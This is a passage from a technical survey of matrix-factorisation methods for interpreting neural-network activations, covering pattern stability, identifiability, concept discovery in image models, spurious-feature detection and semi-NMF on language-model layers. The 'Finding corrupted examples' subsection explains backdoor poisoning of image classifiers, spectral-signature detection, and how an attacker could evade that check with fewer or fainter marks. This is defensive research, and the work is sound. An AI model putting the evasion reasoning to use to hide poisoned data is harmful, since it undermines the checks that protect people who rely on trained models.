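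The test is reliable only if the hidden entries cannot be recovered from near-copies elsewhere in the matrix. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) warns that this condition fails for tables of similarities between images, whose entries depend on one another, and that cross-validation can then make k too large. Activations split by position probably have a similar problem, because neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the image. A pattern that captures only one photograph's texture can therefore still predict a hidden entry in that photograph.

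Hiding larger blocks of the matrix helps. *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (Owen and Perry, 2009) hides the entries where a set of rows crosses a set of columns. The method factorises the part of the matrix that shares no row or column with the hidden block, uses the remaining parts to estimate the missing rows of O and columns of F, and multiplies these to predict the block. For an image network, the analyst should put all the positions from a photograph on the same side of the split. Small blocks tend to give too many patterns and large ones too few. In one of the paper's examples, plain SVD predicted the hidden data better than NMF, so accurate prediction and readable patterns are separate goals.

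Researchers outside neural networks have not agreed on how to choose the number of patterns, k. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) leaves bi-cross-validation out of its comparison, citing reports that the method's results are unclear or unstable. A medical-imaging study, *Whole body dynamic PET kernel reconstruction using nonnegative matrix factorization features* (2025), hides a random 20% of entries ten times for each k. It finds no single method optimal and combines the scores of several.

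### Checking whether patterns recur

If a pattern reflects something in the activations, it should reappear when the analyst starts from different random numbers or uses slightly different data. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure called NMFk that uses this idea. The analyst makes M randomly varied copies of the matrix and factorises each one with the same k. Clustering then sorts the resulting M × k patterns into k groups, each containing exactly one pattern from each run. A silhouette score from −1 to 1 measures how tight and well separated the groups are, and the median of each group becomes the final pattern. The analyst repeats this for every candidate k and looks for a value that gives both stable patterns and a low error.

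The choice of k has to take error into account as well as stability, because small values of k are often stable for trivial reasons. With k = 1, for instance, there is usually only one best answer. *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026) gives a simple example of using both. Going from two patterns to three cut the held-out error by 41.9%, adding a fourth cut it by only a further 13.3%, and the three patterns stayed much the same when the analysis left out single years.

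High stability can also come from the method. *CPG-PAD* (2026), a study of detecting faked faces, repeats semi-NMF with three random seeds but notes that the algorithm starts from a deterministic point, so the seeds add no variation. Non-negative patterns also resemble each other by chance. Two long columns of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) correct for this by shuffling the images and measuring how much similarity remains. They apply a symmetric form of NMF to tables of image similarities from 162 vision models. They tried k from 10 to 200, with five random starts for each value, and chose 50, reporting that the main results did not depend on this choice. The median agreement between repeated runs on the same model was 0.84, where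 1 is perfect. This figure is somewhat inflated because they tuned the similarity measure partly for stability.

### When more than one factorisation fits

Runs may disagree because some stop at a poor local optimum, but also because several factorisations fit equally well. For example, two units and two images could give A = [2 1; 1 2]. One valid NMF is O = A and F = [1 0; 0 1], where each image is a pure example of its own pattern and both patterns involve both units. Another is O = [1 0; 0 1] and F = A, where each unit is a pattern by itself and both images are mixtures. Infinitely many factorisations lie in between, such as O = [3 1; 1 3] with F = [0.625 0.125; 0.125 0.625]. All have zero error and the same k, so they can't be ranked by any error measure.

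The best-known condition that rules this out is separability. O is separable if every pattern has at least one unit that belongs to it alone, and F is separable if every pattern has at least one image that contains no other pattern. *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2013) explains that the equivalent in text analysis is an "anchor" word, which appears in only one topic. Donoho and Stodden introduced the condition to NMF. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) reviews their uniqueness result, which also requires the data to include every possible combination of the parts.

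If both O and F are separable, the factorisation is unique apart from the order and scale of the patterns. The toy example meets this condition because unit 1 belongs only to pattern 1 and unit 3 only to pattern 2, while image 1 contains only pattern 1 and image 2 only pattern 2. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) shows that one can check the condition from the zeros of A, without knowing the factors, and then recover each pattern directly. To do so, one multiplies the column of a pure image by the row of the matching pure unit and divides by the entry where they cross. For image 1 and unit 1, this gives (2, 1, 0) times (2, 0, 2, 4) divided by 2, which is pattern 1 with its correct strengths of 1, 0, 1 and 2. The matrix [2 1; 1 2] fails the check because it has no zeros. In each of its two simple factorisations, only the identity matrix is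 separable.

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most data sets do not meet the condition for both factors. A weaker condition, which *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) credits to Huang and colleagues, requires both factors to be "sufficiently scattered". It does not need pure examples, but each pattern must be absent from some images and some units, and the mixtures must be varied enough. With three patterns, for example, F qualifies if six images each contain two patterns in a 3 to 1 ratio, with one image for each ordered pair. With two patterns, the weaker condition is the same as separability.

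The zeros that ReLU produces make these conditions more plausible for activations. But a unit that responds to several unrelated things belongs to several patterns, and some patterns may have no unit that belongs to them alone. The theorems also apply only to exact factorisations, so for real activations they can help in judging when to trust a result but do not guarantee it.

Finding the best factorisation is a separate difficulty. Vavasis (2007) proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* that exact NMF and finding the non-negative rank are both NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the matrix's size. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) gave such an algorithm for any fixed k in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. A recent preprint, *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026),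 claims that NMF is NP-hard even at k = 2. This can only apply to finding the best approximation, because every non-negative matrix of ordinary rank 2 has an exact factorisation with two patterns. In practice, analysts use local updates, which give no proof that the result is optimal, so every point on an NMF error curve is only an upper limit on the lowest possible error.

### How stable patterns are in practice

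When Fel and colleagues compared patterns from different subsets of images, k-means was the most stable method for ResNet50 and PCA the least. Their other two classifiers gave the same order, with differences between subsets of 0.04 and 0.07 for k-means, 0.16 and 0.17 for NMF, and 0.41 and 0.43 for PCA. Yet PCA gives identical results when it is rerun on the same data, so it would have looked perfectly stable in a test that changed only the seed.

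In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 patterns and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the patterns one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted a pattern as shared if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Only 42% of the patterns qualified. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the patterns in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Two SAEs with 131,000 patterns each, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their patterns.

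Unlike NMF patterns, these patterns can have entries of either sign, and unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a similarity close to 0. The shared patterns therefore agree far more closely than expected by chance. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active patterns per token reduced it.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, compared SAEs with older methods on DINOv2, a large image model. They trained each method four times with different seeds and measured the average similarity of the paired patterns:

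| Method | Average similarity across seeds | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE (keeps the largest strengths) | 0.542 | 90% |
| JumpReLU SAE (learns a threshold for each pattern) | 0.539 | 90% |
| SAE with a penalty on strengths | 0.710 | 84% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89% |

Fel and colleagues take the TopK average of 0.54 to mean that roughly half the patterns recur when the seed changes, but it could also mean that every pattern moves by 57 degrees. In the language models, however, Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups of patterns, one with close counterparts and one without.

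The archetypal SAE achieves its stability by requiring each pattern to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. To reduce computation, the method condenses the data into 32,000 k-means centres and builds the patterns from those. The relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages. For A = [2 1; 1 2], the strict rule leaves only the factorisation in which each image is its own pattern, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are not weighted averages of the two images. The rule selects this factorisation by convention, so the network might still use the other one.

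Part of the measured stability may come from the set-up. In the published pseudocode, each pattern starts as one of the centres, so runs that share the centres also share their starting patterns. The stable dictionaries are also less varied. By their reported stable rank, semi-NMF and the relaxed archetypal SAE have over a sixth of their total squared length along a single direction, compared with less than 1% for TopK. Patterns that partly point the same way are easier to pair, and a shuffled baseline would have shown how much this affects the measured stability.

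A stable method can still miss the right patterns. Convex NMF was the most stable method in the table, but in a test on collages of known objects, its best single pattern for each object identified the object's presence with 76% accuracy on DINOv2. TopK reached 81% and the strict archetypal SAE 95%, so the archetypal constraint seems to help find the right patterns as well as improve repeatability.

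Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report consistency across runs, since labels and conclusions from one dictionary are otherwise hard to reuse. They obtained an average similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This is compatible with the 42% of Paulo and Belrose, because an average is more lenient than a threshold that both sets of weights must pass. Song, Muhamed and colleagues also used half as many patterns and a different part of the network, and they picked the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest patterns to 0.96 for the most frequent, which is a problem for anyone using an SAE to look for rare faults.

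They also point to a theorem under which sparse factorisations are unique. For 16 patterns with three active at a time, it requires about 940,000 suitably chosen samples. Their TopK experiment of this size recovered the true patterns with a similarity of 0.97 from 50,000 samples, so the theorem's requirement is stricter than necessary. For dictionaries with thousands of patterns, the required number of samples is enormous.

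### Different patterns in the same space

Two dictionaries can have no patterns in common and still span the same subspace, as SVD and NMF do in the toy example. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that this explains much of the difference between SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 patterns. About 52% of the patterns reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable patterns accounted for another run's unstable patterns almost as well as for the first run's own.

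In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true patterns in a common two-dimensional plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but found different directions within the plane each time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable patterns, though they do not claim it produces all of them. In GPT-2, the corresponding region is large, with an effective rank of about 60% of the layer's dimensions.

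*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that partly counts against this account. If patterns could rotate freely within a shared region, those with many close neighbours should be the least stable, but in Pythia-70M they were the most stable. Matched patterns were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so they were not merely nearby directions. The share of patterns that were stable fell from 64% with 64 active per token to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256, most patterns were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

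Another reply is that a pattern can be useful without being reproducible. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a practical way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Some patterns that appeared in only one run could still be described accurately, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Song and colleagues accept that such patterns can help with exploration, but want any claim about causes or safety to be supported by measured stability.

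Accurate descriptions are weak evidence by themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and descriptions could still score highly even though few patterns recurred. In the trained model, they compared removing unstable patterns, which vary between runs, with removing a quarter as many stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Removing the unstable patterns did far less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction, so they are mostly not equally good alternatives to the stable ones, at least individually.

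An analyst can pool the patterns from several runs and keep those that recur most often. When Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs this way and trained them briefly, these SAEs were more stable and explained about as much variance as before. With only one run, an analyst can still estimate which patterns would recur. Lim and colleagues did this from six simple statistics, including how strongly a pattern is active and how close its neighbours are. Their classifier ranked a random stable pattern above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using frequency alone.

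## Patterns in image networks and the training-data faults they expose

A pattern that recurs in every run may still mean nothing to people. This is easy to check with images, because an analyst can lay a pattern over a photograph and compare it with outlines that people have drawn. Collins and colleagues did this in 2018 with the by-position factorisation from the first section, which they named Deep Feature Factorization. Later researchers tested whether networks use such patterns, and some traced harmful patterns back to the training data.

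### From activations to object parts

The method works as follows:

1. Run a set of related photographs through a trained network and record the activations at its deepest convolutional layer.
2. Arrange them by position and run NMF with a small k.
3. Reshape each row of F into one heat map per photograph and enlarge the maps to the size of the photographs.
4. To get a yes-or-no mask for a pattern, keep the top quarter of its heat-map values across the whole set.

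Suppose the first two columns of the toy matrix are the left and right halves of one photograph, and the last two are the left and right halves of another. The first row of F, [1 0 1 2], then gives the heat maps [1 0] and [1 2]. Pattern 1 appears in the left half of the first photograph and in both halves of the second, more strongly in the right.

Collins and colleagues tested how well this method finds objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs with boxes marked around the objects. For each of 20 classes, they set k = 1 and drew a box around the largest connected region of each mask. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box, meaning the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is more than half. The percentage of correct boxes, called CorLoc, averaged 42.87 over the classes, and 43.51 with an extra step that refines the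 heat maps. The best competing method they list scored 41.97.

That lead is small and comes from one class. On dogs, the unrefined method scored 67 and the best rival 45, a gap that adds 1.1 points to the 20-class average. It scored only 10 on bottles and 4 on chairs. The fixed threshold may partly explain these low scores, since the masks cover about a quarter of the area however large the objects are. Still, Deep Feature Factorization can also separate an object into parts, whereas the rival produces only a single heat map.

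Collins and colleagues studied parts by varying k, the number of patterns, on small sets of photographs, each set taken on a single occasion. For a gymnast, the single pattern at k = 1 covered most of her body. The patterns separated her midsection from her limbs at k = 2 and distinguished her arms from her legs at k = 3, and a fourth covered the beam at k = 4. They describe this as a hierarchy in the network's activations. NMF does not force the patterns to nest, because it recomputes all of them when k changes, and the nesting is not strict. For elephants, one pattern covered the back and head at k = 3, but at k = 4 one pattern covered the torso, back and head, and another covered the head alone.

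The patterns agreed moderately with hand-drawn outlines. The four elephant patterns had IoU scores of 58%, 36%, 20% and 16%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Collins and colleagues labelled each pattern after seeing where it fell, giving it the label of every part that its mask covered by more than half. Finding whole objects with k = 1 also gave mixed results. After refinement, the method scored 76% on the elephants, compared with 75% for the best rival method, but only 51% on the Taj Mahal, where a supervised method scored 91%.

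On average, patterns matched the labelled parts best when there were three to five of them. This depends partly on how finely people had labelled the parts, because patterns that separate a thigh from an ankle score badly if people outlined only the whole leg. In photographs of motorbikes, two of three patterns corresponded to the top and bottom of the wheels. Patterns for small parts also score badly because the grid is coarse. One reliably located aeroplane wheels but had an IoU of about 2%.

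In 2017, *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, by Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann, applied NMF to the activations of a trained network. Collins and colleagues did so later, believing they were the first. Kolouri's team factorised each photograph's activations separately, cut out the regions that the patterns highlighted and clustered those regions across photographs. Adding a count of the clusters to VGG-19's features raised its accuracy on six classes from 85.2% to 91.5%. For three ResNets the gain was less than one percentage point.

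*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Chris Olah and colleagues, used NMF to reduce thousands of units to a few groups that a person could take in at a glance. The groups apply to only one image and have to be recomputed for the next. According to the article, the choice of matrix should depend on the question, because factorising activations summarises what the network detected, while factorising gradients summarises what would change its output.

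### Putting the patterns back into the network

A pattern can account for much of the activations without affecting the prediction. In an example from Fel and colleagues, the grass in photographs of St Bernard dogs may be necessary to reconstruct the activations but irrelevant to recognising the breed.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, tested for this by replacing A with O F and running the rest of the network on the reconstruction. If the prediction survives, the patterns contain what the network needed. They also measured how much each pattern contributes. In a ResNet, the layers after the last convolutional layer simply average each channel over all positions and take a weighted sum for each class. If w holds the weights for one class, the class score is therefore

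score = Σ_j (wᵀo_j) f̄_j + wᵀr̄ + b

Here o_j is the j-th pattern, f̄_j is its average strength over the image, r̄ is the average of what the patterns miss, and b is a constant. The importance of pattern j is wᵀo_j, which is the same for every image.

In the toy example, let w = (1, 1, −1) and b = 0. Pattern 1 then has an importance of 2 + 1 = 3, and pattern 2 has an importance of 1 − 3 = −2. In the second photograph, the patterns have average strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, so they contribute 4.5 and −1 to a score of 3.5. Applying w directly to the average activations, (3, 2, 1.5), gives the same score.

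Zhang and colleagues fitted 5 to 50 patterns separately for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and each of 200 bird species. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF did almost as well and k-means was clearly worst. With 30 or more patterns, classifying from the PCA or NMF reconstruction reduced accuracy by 2–5%. They chose only among the five leading classes for each image, which is easier than choosing among all of them.

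They then showed 157 people a highlighted region and asked which of five patterns it belonged to, illustrating each pattern with example images. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and data | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but significantly better than k-means only with Inception-V3. With about 17 people in each group, smaller differences would have been hard to detect. On ImageNet, people who saw PCA patterns were right far less often than people who saw NMF patterns but were about as confident, so asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them is a poor substitute for testing them.

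The exact formula holds only when everything after the chosen layer is linear. For earlier layers, Zhang and colleagues average the slope of the class score over many activations, and the importance of a pattern can then differ between images.

### Crops, sub-patterns and human tests

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, factorise the activations of random crops instead of single positions. They average each channel over the crop, so a column of A describes a patch of the photograph. They select images by predicted class rather than true label, so the patterns also cover the network's mistakes.

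They criticise the method of Zhang and colleagues for treating grass at the top and bottom of an image as different concepts. The criticism seems mistaken, because Zhang and colleagues also factorise by position, so one pattern can describe grass anywhere in the image.

CRAFT can also split a pattern that is hard to interpret into sub-patterns. The analyst takes the 10% of crops where the pattern is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged the features. To test the sub-patterns, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, one of which came from a different pattern. Machine-learning experts found the odd one out 70% of the time for the original patterns and 75% for the sub-patterns, a difference that could easily be chance. Non-experts found it 61% and 67% of the time, a difference that was just statistically significant.

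CRAFT averages activations over positions, which discards location, so it needs another way to draw heat maps. For a new image, it finds the non-negative strengths that best reconstruct the activations. It then calculates how small changes in the activations would change those strengths, and traces the effect back to the pixels. With the patterns fixed, the non-zero strengths change as they would in ordinary least squares, and the zero strengths normally stay at zero.

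To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the strengths by random numbers M_j between 0 and 1 and records the class score Y. The total Sobol index of pattern j is

S_j = E[Var(Y | all M except M_j)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variation in the score that remains, on average, when only pattern j can vary. It includes any effect the pattern has in combination with others. If the rest of the network is linear, S_j is the squared contribution of pattern j divided by the sum of all squared contributions. In the toy photograph this gives 20.25/21.25, or 0.95, for pattern 1 and 0.05 for pattern 2. The slopes of 3 and −2 make the patterns look much closer in importance, because they ignore how strongly each is present. However, the Sobol index discards the sign, so an analyst can't see from it that pattern 2 counts against the class.

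The most practical test was whether the explanations help people predict what a network will do. Participants studied some images with the network's answers and explanations, then guessed its answers for new images. Their accuracy, divided by that of people who had seen no explanations, gave these scores:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
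| CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

ACE is an earlier method that clusters image segments. In the husky task, which used a biased classifier, people predicted the classifier's answers correctly in 91–97% of cases with CRAFT explanations and 56–66% without explanations. In the leaf task, where the images are hard for non-experts to classify, CRAFT barely improved on the best heat map. In the fox task, which involved understanding complex failures, people predicted the network's answers less accurately with CRAFT explanations than with none.

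### Deletion tests

An analyst can also check an importance ranking without human participants. The deletion test sets pattern strengths to zero one after another, from the most important pattern to the least, and records the class score each time. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly. In the toy photograph, removing pattern 1 first takes the score from 3.5 to −1, while removing pattern 2 first raises it to 4.5. The insertion test starts with all patterns removed and adds them back. In the CRAFT experiments, on more than 100,000 images, Sobol indices gave better rankings than TCAV scores in both tests.

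In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues extended these tests to more importance measures. They proved that several of these measures, including occlusion (the change in score after deleting one pattern), are optimal for the next-to-last layer. This is because the class score there is a sum of separate contributions, so deleting the largest one first lowers it fastest.

The Sobol index is not on that list, and one good reason is that it doesn't show whether a pattern raises or lowers the score. Suppose three patterns contribute 4, 3 and −3.5 to a score of 3.5. The Sobol index ranks the negative pattern second, and deleting the patterns in that order gives scores of −0.5, 3 and 0. Deleting them in order of signed contribution gives −0.5, −3.5 and 0, so the score is lower after two deletions. There is no such guarantee for earlier layers. In a ResNet50, both the patterns and the importance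 estimates scored better towards the end of the network, which supports the common practice of using a late layer.

The framework's numerical comparison covers k-means, PCA and NMF but leaves out sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Strengths were most concentrated in k-means, where 95% were zero, compared with between 44% and 68% in NMF and none in PCA. Fel and colleagues also measured how far reconstructed activations lie from the nearest real ones. In ResNet50, the distance was 0.36 for PCA and 0.29 for both NMF and k-means.

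That distance also affects the deletion test. A network that receives activations unlike those any real image produces may respond oddly, so the score could drop because the input is strange rather than because the pattern is missing. The test deletes only what the patterns captured, so if the network relies on something in the residual, the ranking can look perfect and still omit the real reason for a prediction.

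### Newer vision models

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on explaining large vision models, still presents CRAFT assuming that activations are never negative. Many current vision models are transformers, whose layers also output negative numbers, so the DINOv2 researchers described in the previous section used semi-NMF, convex NMF and SAEs instead. The importance tests also work with these methods, since the analyst only has to change a pattern's strength and run the rest of the network.

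NMF can also be applied to the features found by another decomposition. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, does this in its image-editing tool *painting with concepts*. Following *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the tool uses NMF to group the features of each image patch into larger units. By changing these units, a user can move flowers to the left, make grass taller or add a dog to a new image. These edits also test whether a unit affects the model's output, for example by checking whether strengthening a grass unit makes the grass grow.

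### From harmful patterns to the training photographs

A network may use a pattern that it should not. In an example from CRAFT, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential patterns were dirt, which is common in training photographs of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear when clearing snow. An ordinary heat map showed where the important pixels were but could not show that the network had matched them to winter clothing.

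The 2023 framework checks a whole class for such problems by finding, for each image, the pattern that contributes most. A pattern's prevalence is the share of images in which it contributes most, and its reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. For lemons, the texture of the peel contributed most in 90% of images. A pattern for piles of round yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%. The same analysis helped explain errors. The network misclassified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

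These cases suggest faults in the training data but do not confirm them. In 2023, Neuhaus and colleagues searched ImageNet more systematically in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. A spurious feature often appears with an object in the training photographs but is not part of it. They call such a feature harmful if its presence alone makes a network predict the object's class.

Their method applies PCA separately to each class, but first multiplies every unit's activation by the class's weight for that unit. In the toy photograph, (3, 2, 1.5) becomes (3, 2, −1.5), which adds up to the class score of 3.5. PCA on these products finds the directions in which the evidence for a class varies. If ψ is the list of products for an image, ψ̄ its average over the class and v_l the l-th direction, that direction contributes

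α_l = (sum of the entries of v_l) × v_lᵀ(ψ − ψ̄)

The contributions of all the directions add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score for the class. PCA's patterns are harder to interpret than NMF's, but this method gives each direction's exact effect on the prediction.

People then inspected the training images in which a direction contributed most and judged whether they showed the object or something else. One direction for hummingbirds corresponded to bird feeders, and one for freight cars corresponded to graffiti. To confirm these findings, Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs that contained the suspect feature without the object. Networks classified many photographs of feeders without birds as hummingbirds. These errors are much stronger evidence than a plausible heat map, because the network makes the predicted mistake on new images. The collected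 photographs form a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 harmful features, and researchers can use it on any ImageNet classifier.

The repair, called SpuFix, subtracts a harmful direction's contribution from the class score whenever it is positive. It requires no retraining or new labels, and it reduced the networks' reliance on the known features with little loss of ordinary accuracy. For example, a feeder in a photograph no longer raises the hummingbird score, so the prediction depends on the rest of the image. However, the faulty photographs stay in the data set, and other networks trained on them can learn the same shortcut.

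### Finding corrupted examples

Some faults are deliberate. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small mark to a few training images and gives them the wrong label. The network learns to predict that label whenever the mark appears, while it continues to perform normally on other images. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry showed in 2018 that a factorisation with a single pattern can often find the corrupted images:

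1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the activations of its images at a late layer and subtract their average.
3. Use SVD to find the direction in which these activations vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its component along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images and train again.

The method works because the mark shifts the activations of all the corrupted images in a similar direction. If a share ε of the images with a label are corrupted, and their average activations differ from those of the clean images by a distance d, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along that direction. Suppose ordinary differences between images give a variance of 2 in one direction and 1 in every other. If 5% of the images are corrupted, d = 6 and the shift is along one of the directions with variance 1, the variance there rises to 1 + 0.05 ×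 0.95 × 36, or about 2.7. This is now the largest variance, so SVD finds the shift and the corrupted images get high scores.

On CIFAR-10, this often removed all the corrupted images. After retraining, the error rate on marked test images was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. Using activations mattered because the corrupted images stood out much less in the raw pixels. The repair also removes some clean images, because Tran, Li and Madry removed one and a half times the expected number of corrupted images. If 5% of a label's images are corrupt, as expected, the repair removes 7.5% of the label's images, and at least a third of those removed are clean.

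An unusual pattern can come from manipulated input images rather than bad training data. Mikriukov and colleagues studied adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make an already trained network give a chosen wrong answer. They attacked five image classifiers and compared the activations before and after. The activations differed more in deeper layers, and in the final layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet their cosine similarity fell to nearly 0.2 for two of the attacks. Factorising the changes revealed components that were mostly specific to the class the attacker had chosen, whatever the original image showed. An analyst who found such a component in a batch of test images could wrongly blame the training set.

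Training faults don't always produce a visible pattern. In the example above, if only 1% of the images are corrupt, the variance along the shift is about 1.4. SVD then picks the ordinary direction with variance 2, and the scores are unrelated to corruption. The same happens if 5% are corrupt but d is 3 instead of 6. An attacker who knows about the test can try to evade it by corrupting fewer images or using a fainter mark, though this may also make the attack less effective. Randomly mislabelled images can be hard to detect because they may have nothing in common, in which case there may be no shared direction to find.

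A fault may affect every image in a class. If all the photographs carry the same watermark, it becomes part of the class average. Spectral signatures and the class-wise PCA of Neuhaus and colleagues both subtract that average, so neither can detect the watermark from variation within the class. NMF does not subtract the average, so it may give the watermark its own pattern, but it may also merge the watermark with the object because the two always appear together. To separate them, the analyst needs photographs that show one without the other.

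## Patterns in language models

In a text, a pattern occupies tokens rather than a region of an image, and each column of A usually stands for one token in one sentence. The same word gives a different column in each sentence because a language model mixes in information from the words before it, so "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "savings" can contain different patterns. The analyst reads the tokens where a row of F is largest, with a few words of context around each, instead of looking at a heat map.

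Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process each token separately. An MLP layer takes a token's residual stream h, computes the activations a = σ(W_K h), where σ is a simple function applied to each unit, and adds W_V a to the stream. Each unit thus adds its own column of W_V, multiplied by its activation.

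Many of these activations are negative, which plain NMF cannot represent. Suppose pattern 2 of the toy example lowers unit 2 instead of raising it, so that O = [2 0; 1 −1; 0 3]. With the same F, the matrix becomes A = [2 0 2 4; 1 −1 0 2; 0 3 3 0]. Clipping the −1 in A to zero changes only one of the twelve entries, but two patterns can no longer reproduce the matrix exactly. Token 3 contains both patterns, and their effects on unit 2 cancel to give 0. Clipping leaves this 0 in place but removes the negative effect of pattern 2 at token 2.

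A layer may also hold more patterns than it has units. *Beyond Top Words* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model can give its features overlapping directions because few of them are present at once. For example, two units can hold three patterns at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If every token contains just one of these patterns, semi-NMF needs all three to reproduce the data, whereas SVD needs only two because it allows negative strengths. However, even with non-negative strengths, d + 1 well-chosen patterns can reproduce any activations of a layer with d units, so separating more patterns than that requires a sparsity rule.

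### An early tool for GPT-2

Ecco, an open-source tool for inspecting transformers, clips negative activations before applying NMF. The rows of its matrix are the units of all the MLP layers stacked together, and the columns are the tokens of the text. Since the layers share one F, this is the joint factorisation of Saini and Papalexakis, except that it leaves out the pixels. The small model DistilGPT2 has more than 18,000 such units, which Ecco reduces to ten patterns by default. Ecco draws each pattern's strength as a small line graph along the text.

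Clipping discards little in GPT-2 because its units use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that never goes below about −0.17. Newer models such as Llama multiply each unit's output by a second signal, which can make activations large and negative, so clipping would discard much more. Ecco's patterns describe only the text being analysed, and by default each token in a ten-token text could have its own pattern. The code fixes the random seed, so a rerun returns the same patterns whether or not they are stable.

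### Semi-NMF on MLP layers

Shafran, Geiger and Geva avoid clipping by using semi-NMF, which requires only F to be non-negative. Barez and colleagues mention that Yun and colleagues had already applied this constraint in 2021, when they factorised the hidden states of an older language model, BERT, in much the same way. Shafran and colleagues added a focus on groups of MLP units and tested whether the patterns change what the model writes.

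They fill F with random numbers between 0 and 1 and O with draws from a standard normal distribution, then alternate between

O ← A Fᵀ (F Fᵀ + λI)⁻¹

F ← F × √( ([OᵀA]₊ + [OᵀO]₋F) / ([OᵀA]₋ + [OᵀO]₊F) )

The first line is ordinary least squares with a small constant λ added for numerical stability. In the second, [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. Both are zero elsewhere, so every quantity under the root is non-negative, and so is the new F. In the signed toy example, if we hold O at its true value and initially set every entry of F to 1, one update gives F = [1.10 0.41 1 1.48; 0.30 1.05 1 0.29] and reduces the squared error from 32 to about 4.2.

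After each round, the method keeps only the largest 1% of entries in each column of O by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. An MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units, so each pattern has about 143 nonzero entries. For GPT-2 Small, with 3,072 units, Shafran and colleagues kept 5%, or about 154. Setting entries to zero can raise the error, so the usual guarantee that it never rises no longer applies.

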